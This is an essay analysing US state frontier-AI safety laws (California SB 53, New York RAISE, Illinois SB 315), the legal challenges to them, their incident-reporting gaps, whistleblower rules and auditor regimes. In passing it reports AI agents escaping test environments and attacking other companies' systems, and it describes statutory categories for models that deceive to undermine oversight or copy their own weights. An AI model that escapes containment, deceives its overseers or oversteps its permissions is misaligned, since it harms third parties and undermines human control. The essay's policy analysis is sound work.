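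*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) made broader versions of the argument much harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to tightly confined sows, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states, so most of the cost fell on farmers who had no vote there. The producers admitted that the law treated Californian and outside farmers alike, but argued that a state may not control how people do business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that have large practical effects outside the state.

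The producers also relied on a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. They lost on that too, but by five votes to four, and no single explanation won a majority. Three of the five doubted that judges could weigh things as different as farmers' costs and voters' moral objections. Most of the court still seemed willing to apply the test in some cases.

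A law that makes developers publish safety frameworks seems fairly likely to survive a challenge under *Ross*. SB 53 applies the same duties to developers in Texas and California, and many of the leading developers are Californian, so it is hard to argue that the state is protecting local companies. Writing and publishing a document is a small burden compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and reducing the risk of mass casualties is a substantial local benefit.

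Challengers can distinguish California's pork law, which applied to meat sold in California, so a farmer could avoid it by selling elsewhere. A state would have a weaker case if it demanded a safety framework for a model that a company trained in Texas and never offered to anyone in the state. The burden could also be heavier if many states demanded incompatible documents. Different deadlines or formats would not be enough, because a company can usually meet the strictest one.

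The First Amendment gives companies a better argument, because it can protect against being forced to speak as well as being silenced. Courts are lenient when a state makes a business disclose plain facts about what it sells. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in advertising if they are reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Disclosure rules outside that category must usually pass a much stricter test.

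Two 2024 rulings by the federal appeals court that covers California worry defenders of disclosure laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that the state had probably violated the First Amendment by making large social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached a similar conclusion about a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. Both laws made companies give their views on contentious kinds of speech, and the court did not treat the required reports as routine factual disclosures.

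A developer could argue that a safety framework is similar. To write one, it has to say what it considers a catastrophic risk, how likely that risk is and which precautions are adequate, and experts disagree about all three. The developer could add that the danger often comes from what a model writes, which is arguably speech too.

California could reply that SB 53 asks about the physical dangers of a product and lets each developer choose its own thresholds. A company that thinks the risk is negligible can say so. Some of the required information, such as whether the company tests for a given danger and who reviews the results, is plainly factual. If a court applied the stricter test anyway, California could cite its interest in preventing mass deaths, one of the strongest interests a government can have. It would then have to show why developers must publish their frameworks instead of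 sending confidential reports to state officials. It has a reasonable case, since outside researchers may notice problems that a small state office would miss, but the *X Corp.* ruling makes the outcome hard to predict.

### How Colorado rewrote its law

Companies and the federal government first tried several of these arguments together in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026.

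Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued on April 9. It claimed that the act would force it to retrain Grok to reflect the state's views on fairness, and that the disclosure duties compelled speech. It also argued that Colorado was regulating business outside the state, because the act covered any system that affected even one resident. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). It argued instead that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because the act pushed companies to discriminate by race and sex but exempted efforts to increase diversity. That argument would not work against SB 53, which does not deal with race or sex.

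The court did not decide any of this. Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause, and on April 27 a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request to block the act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which dropped the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the annual impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, and people who get a bad result can correct their data and ask for human review.

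Colorado had been trying to change the act for a year, so the lawsuits do not fully explain this retreat. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) describes how attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 regular session and again in a special session that August. Polis then convened a group of companies, consumer advocates and others to negotiate a new version. The court paused enforcement because that version was likely to replace the act, so the pause is not evidence of how strong xAI's case was. The federal pressure probably made a compromise more urgent, but industry had objected to the act well before that pressure began.

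The compromise did not satisfy the federal government either. In its proposed statement, the FTC objected that "the new version poses many of the same concerns" because developers might still alter their models to avoid liability for discrimination.

The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Colorado may not be able to enforce it then. The state adopted its detailed regulations in the second half of November, which gave xAI 28 days to ask the court to block the law. If xAI did so, the attorney general would have to wait until 14 days after the ruling to enforce the law, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

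### How Utah's bill died

Unlike Colorado's act, Utah's HB 286 would have been a frontier law. Its sponsor was Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google. The bill's thresholds for computing power and revenue were much like those in SB 53, and it would likewise have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have required a child protection plan for large chatbots that children were likely to use, and allowed whistleblowers to sue.

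The bill cleared a state House committee with no votes against it. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". The bill later died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) concludes that the administration "helped stop" it. That seems fair, though state bills die for many reasons and senators did not have to give theirs.

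The letter had no legal force, and a court could not have reviewed it the way it could review a funding condition or a preemption claim. If it worked, it was because Republican legislators had political reasons to listen to a Republican White House. Legislators in Sacramento or Albany have no such reasons, so this kind of pressure may keep frontier laws out of Republican states while leaving existing laws in Democratic states alone. The pressure has limits in Republican states too. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, so he will be able to introduce a similar bill in the state Senate next year.

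### What the courts have decided

No court appears to have ruled on whether a state frontier law is valid. In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a ruling before Congress passed a statute.

The closest thing to a test involved a very different law, Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, and claimed that the law restricted speech. The Justice Department supported the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4, a federal judge refused to block the law, and xAI appealed.

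According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), xAI lost mainly because it waited about three months after the law was passed to sue and did not show that it would suffer irreparable harm. The judge's reasons had little to do with whether AI outputs are protected speech. A developer that asked a court to suspend SB 53 now would face the same difficulty. The law has been in force since January 2026, so the developer would have to explain why it urgently needed relief from duties it had already been under for most of a year.

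## What state frontier AI laws require

Frontier developers have to plan for three state laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and so does most of Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. Long passages of the three laws match word for word, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident.

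New York adopted this text only on March 27, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act. She had signed a different version on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with legislators, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July as the third state to use what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template". The remaining differences among the three laws are mostly about deadlines, audits and whistleblowers, based on a comparison of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

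| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, but only for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds as California |
| What they must publish | A report with each new model; large developers add a safety framework and risk summaries | Same as California | Same, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report |
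| Reportable incidents | Four kinds, most of them involving actual harm | Same four kinds | Same four kinds |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule |
| Audits | None required | None required | Yearly, for large developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who work on these risks | None in the act | Yes, for staff who work on these risks |
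| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; a state AI office for registration | Attorney general; the emergency management agency for registration |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

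Most of the duties fall on large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies have none of these duties if they only build products on someone else's model.

Between these two groups are companies that train a frontier model but earn less than $500 million a year. A well-funded start-up could be one, because the threshold counts revenue but not investment. It would have to publish a short report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and similar details, none of which would show whether the model is dangerous. It would also have to report critical safety incidents. But in all three laws, the penalties for failing to report incidents apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hid a fatal incident would break the law without owing a fine under it.

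### Companies write the rules they must follow

All three laws centre on a safety framework. In it, a large developer must describe how it decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, what precautions it then takes and how it reviews those precautions before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model used internally might get around the company's oversight.

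The developer must publish this framework, follow it and review it every year. The developer can change or even weaken the framework, but must publish any material change within 30 days and explain the reason for it.

New York and Illinois, like California, leave the content of these commitments to the developer. The California State Assembly committee that analysed SB 53 noted that the bill requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Several leading companies already published such frameworks, as the legislature acknowledged in the bill. SB 53 made publication compulsory for large developers and made them liable to penalties for breaking their own rules.

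Holding developers to their own promises can produce odd results. Suppose one developer promises that two outside biologists will review every model before release, and another promises to "consider external review where appropriate". If both release a model without outside review, the first has broken the law even if its model is harmless, while the second has probably complied even if its model is dangerous. A lawyer might therefore advise a cautious company to promise less.

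A few provisions discourage developers from publishing empty frameworks. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while the California and Illinois laws omit those words. All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although a developer has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Publication also lets outsiders compare frameworks, and a company with an obviously empty one may have to justify it to its customers.

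The "evidence dilemma" described in *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank (Ziosi et al., 2026), is a serious reason for leaving so much to the companies. If legislators write detailed rules too early, they may lock in precautions that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, they may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets the companies choose their methods and makes them disclose evidence that legislators can use later.

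Verification is the weaker part of SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check whether developers comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group wants stricter rules, but its description of the law is accurate. SB 53 requires developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

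Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as having no equivalent in California or New York. The auditor must see unredacted documents but mainly checks whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties, so a developer that fully followed a weak framework could pass.

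### What the laws leave out

No state has set a level of safety that a frontier model must reach, and none makes a developer get approval before releasing one. A developer can publish its risk summaries at the moment of release, so state officials may first read them when the public does. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contact details, and neither law provides for refusing one because a model is unsafe. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any fees it owes.

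Like California, New York and Illinois gave officials no power to stop a model. If a large developer released a model in breach of its own framework, the attorney general could sue under these laws only for a penalty. A developer might rationally prefer paying $1 million to losing a month of sales.

People harmed by a model cannot sue under these laws. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits, and in California only the attorney general can recover the penalty. Victims have to rely on ordinary injury law, which all three laws leave in place.

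In 2024, California legislators passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Before training a model, developers would have had to write a safety protocol and build in the ability to shut the model down fully, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill would also have required outside audits and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critics objected to its new liability for AI-induced harm and to its rule that cloud companies check their customers' identities, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025). Elon Musk and several prominent AI researchers supported the bill, while Meta and OpenAI opposed it.

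Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected in part that a law aimed only at the largest models might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones could be just as dangerous. But he later signed SB 53, which also applies only above a computing threshold, even though the Legislature acknowledged in the bill that smaller companies' models may need further legislation. The heavier duties in SB 1047 were therefore probably the greater obstacle.

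The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed even the milder bill, complaining that it would make developers spend time on "hypothetical risks" instead of demonstrable harms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). In other states too, the strictest bills failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice passed, according to a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (*Toward a Federal Framework*). Legislators therefore knew about most of these omissions and often accepted them to get a law passed.

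Newsom has since moved back towards SB 1047. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he asked for recommendations on outside evaluators and a "kill switch", after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems. He released the recommendations on November 18. They propose that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

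These are proposals, and most would need new legislation. Newsom suggested a special session in September, but his term ends in January 2027, so much of the decision may fall to his successor.

### A theft that nobody has to report

The definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower than the name suggests. All three laws count only four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
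- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Suppose hackers copy the weights of a frontier model from a San Francisco company that has $3 billion in annual revenue and offers the model in every state. The company discovers the theft on Monday, March 1, 2027, when all three reporting duties apply. The hackers could now run the model and remove its safeguards, but they have not yet hurt anyone.

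The company does not have to report the theft of its model weights to California, New York or Illinois. Such a theft must be reported only if it results in death or bodily injury, and this one has not. The company also hasn't lost control of a model in a way that injured someone, and the model has not deceived it.

The theft probably does not count as a realized catastrophic risk under these laws. The loss could be large enough, since the laws count intangible property and the weights of a leading model could easily be worth more than the $1 billion threshold. But the loss must also come from something the model itself does, such as evading its developer's control, and in this case people copied the weights. The argument for counting the theft would be much stronger if the model had copied its own weights to an outside server.

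The 24-hour rule doesn't help, because it also applies only to critical safety incidents. On a literal reading, even if the hackers announced that they intended to make a pathogen, the company could wait to report it until someone was hurt. Most companies would presumably call the FBI at once, but these laws would not require it.

A company that keeps quiet about the theft therefore faces no penalty in any of the three states, with some exceptions that depend on what it has said. If its framework promised to notify the authorities of any stolen weights, keeping quiet would breach the framework and could bring a penalty of up to $1 million in California. (Illinois won't require a framework until 2028.) A company that promised a particular security measure and never installed it could face the same penalty. And if an executive publicly claimed after March 1 that the weights were secure, the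 attorney general could sue over a misleading statement.

Now suppose that on the morning of Monday, March 22, the company learns that someone has used the stolen model to disable a hospital's computers and that a patient has died as a result. The theft is now a critical safety incident. The company has until Thursday morning to report it to New York's AI office and to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. It has until April 6 to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the attack still threatens other patients, the company must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

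A company with $3 billion in annual revenue that reports to none of the three states faces a fine of up to $1 million in each for a first missed report. The total of $3 million is 0.1 percent of its annual revenue. A company with $300 million in revenue would have the same reporting duties, but the state attorneys general could not fine it under these laws for failing to report.

According to the National Law Review, the version of New York's RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 counted theft, unauthorised access and escape of model weights as safety incidents. Under that version, the company would probably have had to report the theft itself. The amended act replaced the list with California's definition. The narrower definition spares a small office from reading about every minor security breach, but legislators could have kept the theft of a complete set of weights on the list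 without creating that problem. Now officials may learn of a theft only after someone has used the stolen copy to hurt people, when it is too late to recover it.

The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents drew attention to the same high threshold. In his September order, Newsom asked for a definition that would include such losses of control even without an injury.

### Employees who speak up

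Officials may be most likely to learn of an incident like the theft from an employee. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The developer also cannot use a contract to prevent such a report.

California's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition of an incident is broader here than in the law's reporting rules, because a theft of model weights counts if it causes property loss. A security engineer who guards the weights should therefore qualify fairly easily. But since the company's silence about a theft might be legal, she would have to show that she reasonably believed there was a danger to the public.

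Her protection also depends on whom she tells. The act covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. It does not list journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, although any member of the public can send that office an incident report. California's general whistleblower law might protect her if she reported to that office and reasonably believed that her employer had broken the law.

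Large developers must also run an internal channel through which employees can report concerns anonymously. The company must give an employee who files a report monthly updates on its investigation. Its officers and directors, except any who are accused, must see the reports and responses at least every quarter, which makes it harder for directors to claim later that they weren't told.

Under California law, if an employee shows in court that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can ask for a temporary order while the case continues, and a judge can make the company pay her legal fees if she wins.

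Illinois copied California's ban on retaliation and its internal reporting channel, and also protects reports made to the Illinois emergency management agency. It left out California's rule on the burden of proof and relies on its existing Whistleblower Act for further protection. New York's original act also protected employees, but the amended version does not. Employees there must rely on the state's general labour law, which protects reports of suspected illegality and of substantial dangers to public health or safety.

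### How a state law reaches the whole country

A frontier developer normally publishes one framework online for all its models, so people in every state can read the document that California requires. The company could write a separate framework for each state, but it would gain little and would face awkward questions about the differences.

California also has an advantage over other states because many of the leading developers are based there. Singer and Phillips-Robins count California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions with the greatest capacity to bind frontier developers. A company might stop offering a chatbot in a small state to avoid a law there, but leaving California could mean moving its headquarters and much of its staff. Even then, SB 53 might still apply, since its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention where the company is.

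New York's RAISE Act is explicitly limited to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. That still covers almost any model on general sale, including one that a company trained in Texas and runs on computers in Oregon.

The reporting duties are just as broad, because none of the laws requires an incident to happen within the state. If a frontier model caused a death in Ohio, its developer would have to report it to California, New York and Illinois, but probably not to Ohio. New York's office may pass reports on to "other governmental entities", which should include Ohio officials. California's list of recipients includes its own legislature and governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which most likely means Californian ones.

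The strictest deadline also tends to become the national one, because a company that has written a report for New York within 72 hours has little reason to keep it from California for another twelve days. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, described the Illinois law as part of a "state-driven national standard", which is close to accurate for transparency. No national body enforces this standard, however. Ohio residents benefit from the disclosures, but they can't vote in the states that require them, and Ohio's attorney general can't enforce the requirements.

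California lets developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own rules if its Office of Emergency Services has designated that standard. Once a developer tells the office that it will do so, failing to meet the federal standard violates California law. The office can designate guidance documents as well as laws and regulations, so a voluntary federal standard could become binding on a developer that chose to follow it.

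California lets developers follow a federal standard in place of its incident reporting rules, but they would still have to publish their frameworks. The federal standard need not require reports to the state, so California could accept it and stop receiving incident reports directly. New York avoided that by requiring developers to send copies of their federal reports to its office at the same time. In Illinois, complying with a designated federal standard satisfies the whole state act, but only if the standard also requires independent audits.

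SB 53 also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency. A defence contract that required secrecy about a model might therefore override the duty to publish that model's risk summary, without any vote in Congress.

California and Illinois bar local governments from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, for much the same reason that companies give for wanting a single federal rule.

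### Whether the states can do the job

Under California's frontier AI law, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. Its staff know how to coordinate disaster response, but judging whether a model deceived its developer requires different expertise.

The office has recruited at least some of it. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works there. But the office competes with AI companies for such people. Another of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

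The office's legal powers may limit it more than its staffing does. A developer's incident report only has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the incident involved internal use. SB 53 requires the office to review the report but gives it no power to inspect the company or demand the underlying records. The attorney general can investigate more aggressively but first needs some reason to suspect a violation.

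On paper, New York's AI regulator is better equipped than California's or Illinois's. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large frontier developers pay for it in proportionate shares, so it does not have to compete with other state programs for funding. It can also write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, which might let it restore a requirement to report stolen model weights without new legislation. California's office can make rules under SB 53 only to designate a federal reporting standard. Illinois also charges its developers, but its act does not give the emergency management agency a comparable general power to add duties.

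Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well these laws work. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests in all three states, and even the California legislators who receive them may see redacted versions, CalMatters (2025) reported. California must begin producing anonymous, aggregated annual summaries in January 2027, followed by New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. If California's first summary lists very few incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether little went wrong, companies failed to report incidents, or the legal definition of an incident excluded most of what went wrong.

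Ziosi and colleagues consider early implementation choices unusually important, including how much detail officials expect in a framework and how they prioritize incidents. They also conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Their third concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over developing better AI.

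SB 53 is poorly suited to that last problem because much of it depends on a model's release. A developer publishes its risk summary when it makes a model available to others. If it keeps the model to itself and uses it to build a successor, the public may never see a summary. The state would have to rely mainly on the confidential assessments of internal use that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. California lets the developer set a different schedule if it is reasonable, while New York and Illinois require their officials to agree to the change. Even three months is a long time, because a developer may train a new model and start using it before the next assessment is due.

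## Private auditors as the ones who check

Under SB 53, developers write the documents describing their own precautions, and California's emergency office has few ways to test them. When the state passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argued, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

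A private auditor can pay market salaries and revise its tests without waiting for a legislature, whereas officials who did the checking themselves would have to outbid AI companies for staff. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, expects licensed auditors to attract former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete over how to meet them. Governor Newsom chose Hadfield as one of four experts to advise California on its September order, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026).

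A government can't leave all the checking to private auditors, because officials still have to tell good auditors from bad ones. King therefore wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, which could supply testing methods that both officials and companies trust.

### Following the framework and having a good one

Suppose a developer's framework promises to have ten biology students try to plan a pathogen's release with each new model's help, and to hold the model back if more than five succeed. A compliance auditor checks whether the company ran the test, recorded the results honestly and followed its own rule. An adequacy auditor asks whether students are the right testers and whether five successes out of ten is too many to allow.

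The first job mostly requires access to records and some persistence. The second requires a view on how dangerous models are and which precautions work, and experts disagree about both. King compares the first to glancing at an essay to see that a student answered the question, and the second to judging whether the argument is sound.

Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual audits from 2028. These audits will mainly address compliance, but they could still reveal a lot, because a company that skipped its promised tests would have to hide this from an auditor who had seen its unredacted documents.

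### California's voluntary verifiers

Two new California laws regulate auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. The first, SB 813, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk as independent verification organizations, or IVOs (enacted text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The second, AB 1405, creates a public registry. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law must register first.

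In April 2025, SB 813 would have granted civil immunity for harms caused by any AI model that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later version would have set up a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators dropped both the immunity and the commission. The only legal benefit left is a sentence making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

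That sentence gives developers only a modest reason to volunteer for an audit. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, finds the sentence's exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also work against a developer. If the auditor had listed six weaknesses and the developer had fixed only two, the report would greatly help an injured person's lawyer.

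Neither law gives officials the audit results. Under AB 1405, the auditor delivers its report to the company that hired it, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). IVOs must report to the agency and the Legislature every year, but those reports cover their methods and funding, not their findings about specific models.

Newsom ordered the agency to publish the criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, and finish key work on the registry by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Both dates are earlier than the statutes require. The order can speed up the agency's work, but it can't move up the ban on unregistered auditors, which the Legislature set for 2029.

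### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An evaluator working on site could see how a company uses a model internally before its release, the area where SB 53 is weakest. She would also rely less on documents the company selected.

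Embedded evaluators resemble the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, except that those inspectors work for the federal government and the plants cannot remove them. A company that voluntarily embeds evaluators can end the arrangement, subject to its contract. No frontier AI law requires the evaluators to tell officials what they see, and SB 53's whistleblower rules may not cover them because those rules protect employees.

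Six days after Amodei's commitment, Newsom asked his advisers whether the law should require frontier companies to have an IVO on site for regular audits, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. A legal requirement would at least stop a company from dismissing its evaluator without hiring another.

### How a federal verifier would work

The most detailed plan for judging whether precautions are good enough is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July. Large developers would be audited for compliance every year. "Very large" ones would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

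A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would prescribe fixes and how it would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only if every element of the plan was adequate and the applicant was independent of the AI industry. Judging independence could be awkward if many of the best applicants had recently left AI companies.

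Each very large developer would choose its own IVO. A company counts as very large only if it has more than $5 billion in revenue as well as the $10 billion in development spending, so one that spent $15 billion before earning much revenue would not be covered. King calls this a loophole and would make meeting either threshold enough.

The bill bars large developers from making a compliance auditor's fee depend on the result, but section 5, which governs IVOs, sets no payment terms. A company that must "retain" an IVO will presumably pay it. Commerce would have to write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding, and could include the same ban in those rules.

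The IVO could demand unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff, including for models the developer uses only internally. The developer could impose narrow security and confidentiality rules, and the IVO would have to describe any significant limit on its access in its report.

Suppose an IVO reports on March 1 that a developer's safeguards against misuse are too weak. The report goes to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company can't negotiate over the wording first. By March 15 the company must explain to the IVO what it will do. The IVO then has a week to give an opinion on whether that is enough. By March 31 the company must send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The next full report is due within six months. If the IVO concludes that new evidence undermines an earlier favourable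 finding, it must issue a supplement within seven days.

Section 5 doesn't itself require the developer to make the recommended changes, although Commerce's regulations would specify when corrective action is mandatory. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and was the source of California's SB 813, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

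If the IVO determines that inadequate precautions pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model. The 72 hours start when the IVO makes that determination, so an IVO that took three weeks to decide whether an alarming result was real could still meet the deadline.

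An IVO would lose its licence if its plan proved materially misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if its methods became obsolete, or if it lost its independence. It would also lose its licence if it verified a model whose catastrophic risk turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This exception rewards IVOs for reporting problems, but it may also encourage them to pad their reports with every weakness they can think of.

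### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

An IVO would have to decide whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. In its simplest form, the test is whether

B > p × L

where B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause. If a model should bring $100 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, it passes as long as the probability is below 5 percent. If the benefits are only $20 billion, the limit falls to 1 percent. A more useful model may therefore be more dangerous.

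One argument for such a test is that a fixed limit on risk would not account for a model's benefits. A model that greatly speeds up vaccine development, for example, could save more lives than it endangers.

But nobody knows how to measure p. If an auditor relied only on the safety record of past models, she would need about 300 comparable models without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that p was below 1 percent per model, and there aren't that many. Tests can show that a model gives useful help with a pathogen, or that testers failed to get past its safeguards, but not how many people will try to misuse it, how capable those people are or whether the police will stop them.

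The benefits are nearly as uncertain, and most forecasts of them will come from the developer. The bill also doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the benefits. If a competitor already sells a model that is almost as good, the new one may add only a small part of its apparent value. The comparison is also uneven, because the benefits can include every small convenience while the harms count only if they meet the definition of a catastrophe.

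In practice, IVOs will probably rely on a list of capability tests and required safeguards, and treat developers that satisfy it as having met the standard. That would be workable, but the plans that Commerce approves would then determine how much risk is acceptable.

### When the audited company pays

Credit ratings offer good evidence on whether it matters who pays, because the agencies switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

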